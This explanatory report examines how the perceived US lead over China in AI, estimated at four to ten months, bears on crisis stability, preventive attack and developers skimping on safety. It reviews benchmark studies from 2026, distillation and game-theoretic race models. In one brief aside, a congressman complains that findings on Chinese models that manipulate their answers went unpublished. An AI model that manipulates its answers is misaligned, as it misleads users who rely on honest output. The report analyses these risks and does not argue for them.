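# How the size of a perceived AI lead affects crisis stability and arms-race stability

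## What is an AI lead, and what does stability mean?

An AI lead is the gap between the side with the most capable artificial intelligence and the side behind it. In most writing on the subject, the leader is the United States and the follower is China. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says China's best models trail American ones by "several months or more". The size of the lead may affect the chance of a disaster in two ways. Developers who think a rival is close behind may skip safety work to finish first. A government that expects to fall far behind may attack the leader's AI programme, or escalate some other dispute, before the balance of power shifts against it.

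These dangers seem to call for opposite remedies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the risks are greatest in a tight race and that every month of lead would matter for safety. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, covers both dangers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Miles Brundage argues in his chapter that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller, in another chapter, thinks a rival might be especially likely to attack when its competitor seems about to win and become far more powerful.

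A lead large enough to let the leader slow down might also be large enough to frighten the follower. Perhaps a moderate lead is safer than a very small or very large one. To test that idea, we first have to define what a lead measures and what counts as safe.

### Four measures of a lead

The benchmark gap is the difference between the two sides' scores on the same test. The raw lead is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing now. The compute ratio is the ratio of the two sides' computing power, meaning their chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

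An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose the leader's best system scores 80 on some test, the follower's scores 68, and both have been gaining 2 points a month. The benchmark gap is 12 points and the raw lead is six months. Suppose also that the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute, and that only 0.4 of its 2 points a month come from its own research, while the other 1.6 come from copying the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower slows down because there is less left to copy each month. Assuming that copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up. A second follower that has the same score and as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, needs only six.

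| Measure | Follower that mostly copies | Follower that does its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| Raw lead | 6 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | about 12 months | 6 months |
| Compute ratio | 5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The example is a simplified version of a model by the economist Li Gan. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it had the leader's compute. The second figure is shorter than the six-month lead because the follower would cover the same ground with more compute than the leader had when it first did so. Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate any country's capabilities.

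Gaps in benchmark points are also hard to convert into time. In Gan's scenario, development from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to an AI better than top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months and the second half about 3, because better models speed up the research. A gap of half the scale could therefore represent about 15 months of work or about 3, depending on where it falls on the scale.

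The compute ratio has a different weakness, which is that chips only help a project that can use them. Anthropic, the American AI developer, argued in 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, which it called the most important ingredient for frontier models. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, credited the United States with five times China's compute and still expected China to be only three to six months behind. It explained that both countries split their chips among many companies and uses. Google, probably the best supplied American firm, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, and OpenAI had 5–10%. A follower that pooled its chips in one project could close the gap without buying any more. The ratio is perhaps a hint about how fast each side could move and a poor guide to where each stands.

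All four measures concern the most advanced models, but a lead could also be defined in other ways. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. A country could be ahead in one of these races and behind in another.

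### Why the perceived lead drives decisions

The perceived lead is how large a government or developer believes the lead to be, whether or not that belief is correct. Governments can't measure their lead directly, so they estimate it from published test scores, chip purchases, intelligence reports and the claims of companies promoting their products, and then act on the estimate. The two sides may hold different beliefs about the size of the lead.

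In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that decision makers in security matters generally act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. One of his examples is the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how much of its lead the country could safely lose. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was so large that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the weapon first.

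Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues applies this to AI. He argues that the actual rate of progress toward AGI matters less for the risk of war than what leaders believe about that progress and expect from it. In the same volume, James Fearon gives technical reasons to doubt that AGI could ever make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. He may well be right, but his argument prevents an attack only if the leaders concerned accept it.

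Beliefs about AI can also make a lead matter less than its size suggests. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as aiming to use AI across industry and public services rather than to build AGI. Mueller also says Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. If that is China's view, a lead that US officials consider decisive may cause Chinese leaders little alarm, and so give them little reason to attack.

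### The security dilemma and the two kinds of stability

In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary saw it as a means to conquer Britain. Jervis thinks the British were half right, since Germany did aim its navy at them, but that they overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany. Computing power can create the same problem. A government may buy it to protect itself against a rival's breakthrough, and the rival may think the government is seeking a breakthrough of its own.

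Jervis argues that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated has time and room for error, so it can wait and see and need not match every move. A comfortable AI lead would give the leader this margin. But Jervis also warns that if a state is safe because it is much stronger than others, it could use that safety to exploit them, so they grow apprehensive and arm. He thought it best for a state to be able to withstand being cheated without much harm, yet be unable to use its security to menace anyone. A large lead in a technology with military uses seems unlikely to meet the second condition.

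Cold War strategists had two terms for situations in which this sort of fear stays under control. *Crisis stability* means that neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If whoever fires first can destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground, even a government that wants peace may fire once it thinks war is likely, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin judged this advantage of striking first to be the most mischievous feature of the strategic weapons of their day. Jervis's later essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* quotes the passage and calls crisis stability the central contribution of that generation of writers.

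*Arms-race stability* means that neither side gains enough from building faster to set off a matching response. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, the nuclear analyst James Acton (2013) treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one problem on different timescales. In his account, a state that fears a nuclear first strike can use its weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over several years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. This seems to have been part of his reason for sending missiles to Cuba, and the same worry about the survival of his forces helped produce a long Soviet build-up.

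Acton defines crisis stability and arms-race stability narrowly, in terms of nuclear weapons and the fear that an opponent will use them first. Writers on AI use the terms more broadly, so that "building" includes chips, data centres and research, and a "strike" may be a cyberattack on a laboratory. As in Acton's definitions, a perceived incentive still counts as much as a real one.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

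A government launches a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to strike. It launches a *preventive attack* because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, even if no attack is imminent. Soviet war planning in the 1960s was pre-emptive, since according to Acton it rested entirely on striking before an American attack. Bombing a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI some years from now would be preventive. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful but preventive war usually is not.

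Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. He uses the term loosely to cover missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats, against targets ranging from chip factories and power lines to researchers. The attacker could be the follower, or it could be a leader that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly.

The classic theory of crisis stability dealt mainly with pre-emption. It considered how vulnerable each side's weapons were and how likely war seemed, but Jervis points out that it left out how much each state expects to get from continued peace. This is a serious gap for the study of AI leads, because a follower that expects continued peace to end in its subordination may find war less unattractive, even if all its missiles are safe and no attack on them is imminent.

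### What a game-theoretic model can show

Much of the research on AI races uses game-theoretic models. The modeller lists the players and each player's choices, assigns a number (the payoff) to how good each outcome is for each player, and works out what players who care only about payoffs would do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

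Gan gives illustrative payoffs for a pause in AI development. Each country either pauses or advances, with no monitoring. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If both countries pause, each gets 2.5, but either could get 3.2 by advancing alone, so a joint pause is not an equilibrium. If both advance, each gets 1.0, and a country that paused alone would drop to 0.6. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which joint advance is the only equilibrium even though both countries would prefer a joint pause.

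Jervis compares it with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate will trap a stag, which they all want most, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead. Lowering the 3.2 in the table to 2.0 turns Gan's game into a Stag Hunt. A joint pause and a joint advance are then both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these numbers, a country expects to do better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause. A change in one government's estimate of the other is enough to change the outcome, even if the technology stays the same.

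A model of this kind can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and which assumptions it depends on, but not that those assumptions are true. Gan assumes the ranking of the four outcomes and says that no evidence guides two of the values behind them. A modeller can also leave out the option that matters. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which ranked the outcomes much as a game theorist would: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build. It recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

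Acton similarly complains that Cold War models of nuclear exchange included silo hardness and missile accuracy, which analysts could easily quantify, but left out emotion, bad advice and miscalculation. He concludes only that we should not confuse stability with any particular attempt to calculate it, not that the idea is worthless.

### Accidents, attacks and escalation

"Risk" in this literature can mean any of three harms, and a lead affects each differently. One is an accident from unsafe development, in which a developer releases or loses control of a system it has not made safe. This needs no hostile act, and the damage may fall on both countries. Gan's example assumes, for illustration, a 10% chance of catastrophe if both sides pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

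An attack on a rival's AI programme is a deliberate attempt to delay it, and may be as small as an act of untraceable sabotage. Escalation in a crisis is different because the quarrel may have nothing to do with AI. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, imagines a war over Taiwan in which either power strikes the other's AI sector simply to weaken it. Fearon doubts that a leader would plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood, even one who believed that AGI had improved the odds. He sees more danger in "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis", a problem Schelling described earlier.

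One harm can lead to another. For example, a covert attack that is discovered may start a crisis that escalates. But a measure that reduces one harm can make another harder to reduce. Stronger defences around data centres make a preventive attack less likely to succeed, but some proposals for reassuring a rival depend on leaving those data centres exposed, as Mueller points out.

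## How large is the US lead, and what do the two sides believe?

In most tests from 2026, the best American models have a raw lead of four to eight months over the best Chinese ones. Several of these tests compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with *closed* models, which stay on their developers' servers. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap between the two kinds is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries, although it misses closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4.

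### What the tests found

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is lenient, and the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months.

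The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises as its ability increases relative to the question's difficulty, and it uses all the test results to estimate one ability score per model. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

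DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI committed to its list of nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were private, held by CAISI or by others. On those two, V4 scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% in abstract reasoning, and 44% against 78% in translating software between programming languages. On the three public mathematics tests, V4 was no more than three points behind.

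In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, the only area it tested. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched a February model from Anthropic on 70 short tasks and a November model on simulated networks, which an AI must attack from start to finish without help. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months.

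UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. It also warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models.

The next Chinese model did better but was still far from the front. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of the flagship model from Moonshot, a Beijing company. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control through any of 41 browser flaws, while the best models did so through 20 on average. The two institutes did not convert these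 results into a lag in months. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cyber index. That index uses different tests from UK AISI's, so we can't tell whether the gap grew over the summer.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is lowest on the day a new Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. A follower that is four months behind on release day and releases nothing for the next six months will end up ten months behind. Epoch AI's daily average allows for this, but UK AISI's comparison of release dates does not. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) doesn't allow for it either in the 3.4-month lag it calculated for GLM-5.2 in June. According to its notes, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching an older closed model, when the best closed model already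 had 60.

| Estimate | Date | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Closed Chinese models, unreleased American ones |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months | Unreleased models |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Other skills, and networks with active defenders |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Other skills |

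Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have assumed a similar lag of four to eight months, but this is an input to their scenarios, not a measurement.

### The gap in computing power

Compute suggests a bigger lead than the tests do. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin and consists partly of experiments that DeepSeek published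 with its R1 model.

The compute ratio depends on whose chips we count. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio between the two countries at 16 to 1, while the AI Futures Project put it at 5 to 1. Both numbers could be right if the 16 applies only to the leading labs, as ChinaTalk describes it. Neither figure separates the compute used to train new models from the compute used to serve customers.

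ChinaTalk concludes that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind today if it had no American models to learn from. The larger figure suggests that catch-up time is longer than the raw lead, as in Gan's scenario, although it is not itself an estimate of catch-up time.

### Why the true lead is hard to see

All the tests above compare models that the public can use or that developers have announced for release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, for safety or commercial reasons, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this, but that is its author's personal estimate, and the right correction would change whenever release policies did. If an American lab holds a finished model for three extra months of safety testing, the visible lead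 shrinks by up to three months, although the lab is no less capable than before. A Chinese government watching public benchmarks could mistake that delay for weakness.

Delaying a release also affects the follower's real progress, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

Distillation makes it hard to know how much of a follower's ability would survive if it lost access to the leader's models. Anthropic says its defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has dropped from 54% to under 1%. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Resellers in China offer access to American models through foreign accounts. A rival can also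 still train on the edits and commands a model produces when it writes software, because these remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

In ChinaTalk's view, China has copied most in coding and is closest to the United States there. This would make the gap look smaller on coding tests than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain the wide gap in cyber skills. A plausible guess is that the public versions of American models carry safeguards against hacking requests, which leaves distillers with less to copy.

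Benchmarks also introduce error. When most good models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer separate them. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly. This is less of a concern for CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 itself and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

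Two comparisons from late 2026 show how misleading percentages can be. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, reported that the best Chinese models were 3% behind the best American ones. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, this gap was a record low, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from one leaderboard, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of 28% on another index, where the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. A new American model and a change in the second index's method account for some of the difference. But it isn't credible that China lost a quarter of its relative ability in under two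 months, and neither percentage measures how far behind China is in time.

Which country leads also depends on what we measure. The United States is far ahead in sales. 80,000 Hours says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet most Chinese developers give their best models away, and these are popular around the world, including in the United States. China may lead in robotics and manufacturing. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports a survey with favourable findings about China's use of AI in the physical world. Military use is the hardest to rank. The hacking tests come closest to measuring it, but they show what a model can do in a laboratory, not what either country's armed forces have done with it.

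### What each side says about the gap

American politicians and officials mostly give estimates close to the test results. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote in an August letter to the Commerce Department (2026) that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their answers.

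Sullivan and Sacks disagree more about what the lead implies than about its size. Sullivan called the lead "material" and warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety. Sacks, as 80,000 Hours quotes him, concluded that "every month counts", an argument against slowing down. A six-month lead can support either view, depending on how much a person thinks might happen in six months.

Some statements about the US lead have an obvious purpose. In September 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared in a NIST press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He was presenting his own department's evaluation and crediting the president's AI plan. By contrast, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation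 and asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with those rivals, so it would gain from such controls. Its claim about distillation may still be right, but this interest is a reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders.

Analysts who look at the market often think the gap matters less than the tests imply. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Customers who need only those tasks may see no US lead.

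Chinese companies and media describe a smaller gap. DeepSeek's technical report presents V4 as competitive with the American frontier. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily reported the 3% figure and said that a wider group of Chinese developers was increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. This coverage shows what Beijing is content for people to read, but it is much weaker evidence of what the leadership believes. Beijing may care less about the frontier than Washington does because it focuses on industry and public services. However, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress that China's military and security agencies have also long wanted AI for attack and defence.

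The two sides disagree most sharply about why the gap is small. Anthropic attributes nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models to Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture. The United States can widen its lead by guarding its models if Anthropic is right, but if Moonshot is right, such defences will achieve little and Americans who rely on them will overestimate their future lead.

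### October to December 2026

Until early autumn, press coverage was mostly about China catching up. Chow (2026) wrote in July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that Chinese advances had brought American policy to a crossroads. ABC News gave a similar account in September in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By late November, the coverage was about China falling behind again.

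This happened because Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their defences against distillation, and because a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the defences had helped to delay it and that the chip rule could push it into 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but privately expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship might then arrive around mid-2027. The source is anonymous, but the forecast is more pessimistic than anything Moonshot has said in public.

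A longer interval between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer, going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months to the average. In practice, other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime, so the average would rise by less. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China.

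The full effect will take time to appear. Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the defences against distillation hurt first, because they affect the later stages of training that produce interim updates. The loss of compute hurts the large training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects the damage to vary by company, since Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on overseas Nvidia chips while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Existing overseas suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months, but doesn't explain how it reached that estimate.

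### A range to use in the models

Four to ten months seems a reasonable estimate of the raw US lead at the end of 2026. The low end comes from Epoch AI's lenient test and UK AISI's short tasks. The high end adds ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to CAISI's eight. I think seven or eight months is most likely, but the two-month correction is one person's judgement, and the chip rule could push the lead past ten months during 2027. Catch-up time is probably longer, perhaps about a year, but that estimate comes from modelling rather than measurement. The United States therefore does not appear to have the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic argues for.

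The perceived lead varies more widely. Someone relying on DeepSeek's own results would put it at two months, someone relying on the LiveBench scores might see no lead, and Sacks's upper figure is nine months.

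## Why would a narrow lead make developers less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short game-theoretic model of how developers might skip safety work when a rival is close behind. A journal version followed in 2016, and other researchers have since extended the model or replaced parts of it.

### The leader's choice, step by step

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

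Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability (the paper also solves two cases in which they know less). Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the second-best. How careful the leader is then follows in four steps.

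1. The leader chooses s. The follower's capability is lower by Δ, so it can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. If it does so, its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins and the leader's AI works with probability s. The follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The follower holds back if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. Rearranged, the condition is that s is no greater than Δ/e.

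The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. Safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is at least e takes every precaution. The risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e when the lead is smaller than e, and zero otherwise.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05, for a payoff of 0.05. It gets the same payoff by holding back (0.2 × 0.25), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3 compared with 0.1 from losing. It would overtake, and the leader's payoff would drop from 0.25 to about 0.06. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of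 0.75, and the risk is 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, there is no risk.

Both teams in this example know the odds and want to avoid a disaster. The leader still accepts a 75% chance of one because, if it were more careful, it would lose to a less careful follower.

The formula Δ/e depends on the small assumption that the follower won't set its own safety so low that it would regret winning. Without this assumption, if both teams choose at the same time, a lead of 0.2 is consistent with any leader safety from 0.2 to 0.25, though the lower values require a follower that violates it.

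In the model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If we read scores as time, the same lead in months can be wide or narrow, depending on how long full precautions would take. Suppose the lead is eight months, which is close to the most likely figure for the United States, and enmity is 0.8. If full precautions take 10 months, the lead is 0.8 and the leader takes them all. If they take 20 months, the lead is 0.4 and the risk is 50%. If they take 40 months, the lead is 0.2 and the risk is 75%. These figures only illustrate the model, and nobody knows how long full precautions would take for a very powerful AI. Without a rough estimate, we can't say whether eight months is a comfortable lead.

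### Enmity, rivals and the reward for cutting corners

Enmity determines how long a lead the leader needs. This table gives the risk of disaster in the model for three levels of enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

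In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 improves safety as much as doubling the lead. They suggest that rivals could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival win, though some governments may feel that way about some rivals.

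Pledging to share profits can also lower enmity, at least between companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule to the model under which every developer pledges part of any enormous future profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so losing is less bad. If all firms pledge half and value the donated money as highly as their own profits, enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.4, and the risk at a lead of 0.2 falls from 75% to 50%. If firms like the donations less, and rate them 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls only to 0.5 and the risk to 60%. In the model, firms have most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous. But Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts and keep the money, and a pledge between the United States and China would have no court to enforce it.

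The number of teams matters indirectly, because more teams make a small gap between the top two more likely. For any given gap, teams further back have no effect. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. The average gap between the top two is then the maximum divided by one more than the number of teams. With a maximum of 0.6, the average gap is 0.2 for two teams and 0.1 for five.

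The maximum also represents how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When it is low, all teams are nearly equal, so a small cut in safety can decide the race. Cutting safety gains little when the maximum is high, because skill then usually decides the race. The next table shows the risk averaged over all possible leads, calculated from the paper's formula with enmity at 0.8.

| Highest possible capability | Two teams | Five teams |
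|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (cutting corners pays well) | 75% | 88% |
| 2.0 (skill usually decides) | 35% | 60% |

When capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every developer to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues don't think anyone can do much to change the importance of capability, since it depends on the technology. Their one suggestion is to steer research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

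A long American lead over China would not necessarily make American developers careful. In the model, caution depends on the gap between the best team in the world and the second-best, and both may well be American. OpenAI could be eight months ahead of every Chinese company and still be level with Anthropic. Enmity is perhaps lower between two American firms than between two governments, which would help. But a national lead makes developers more careful only if something stops the leading country's own companies from racing each other.

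*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race of this kind among evenly matched companies in one country. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Being careless here means moving too fast, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a slower company knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. In Gan's illustrative calibration, two racing companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three companies, the share rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. With four or five, the figures are 95% and 81%. If a common rule set the pace for three companies, the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparisons between cases are more useful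 than the percentages themselves.

The same paper considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. To test the effect of safety effort alone, Gan's model has every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the labs respond to the extra safety by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. They still have reason to hurry because each lab gains as much as before by arriving early.

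### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Economists studied patent races long before anyone modelled AI races. In their models, speed costs money and safety isn't a factor. The models are still relevant because an AI developer that feels it must move as fast as possible has a reason to skip whatever slows it down, including safety work.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms that must each complete a certain number of research steps. In each period, a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's choice only after the period ends.

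If the firms are level, both pay for the fast pace, at least once the finish is near enough for the prize to cover the cost. If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader relaxes to the slow pace. With a gap of one step, the outcome is uncertain. If the leader always took the slow pace, the follower would catch up, but if it always took the fast pace, the follower would drop out and the leader would no longer need to hurry. So both firms act unpredictably, with the leader mixing the slow and fast paces and the follower mixing the fast pace with dropping out.

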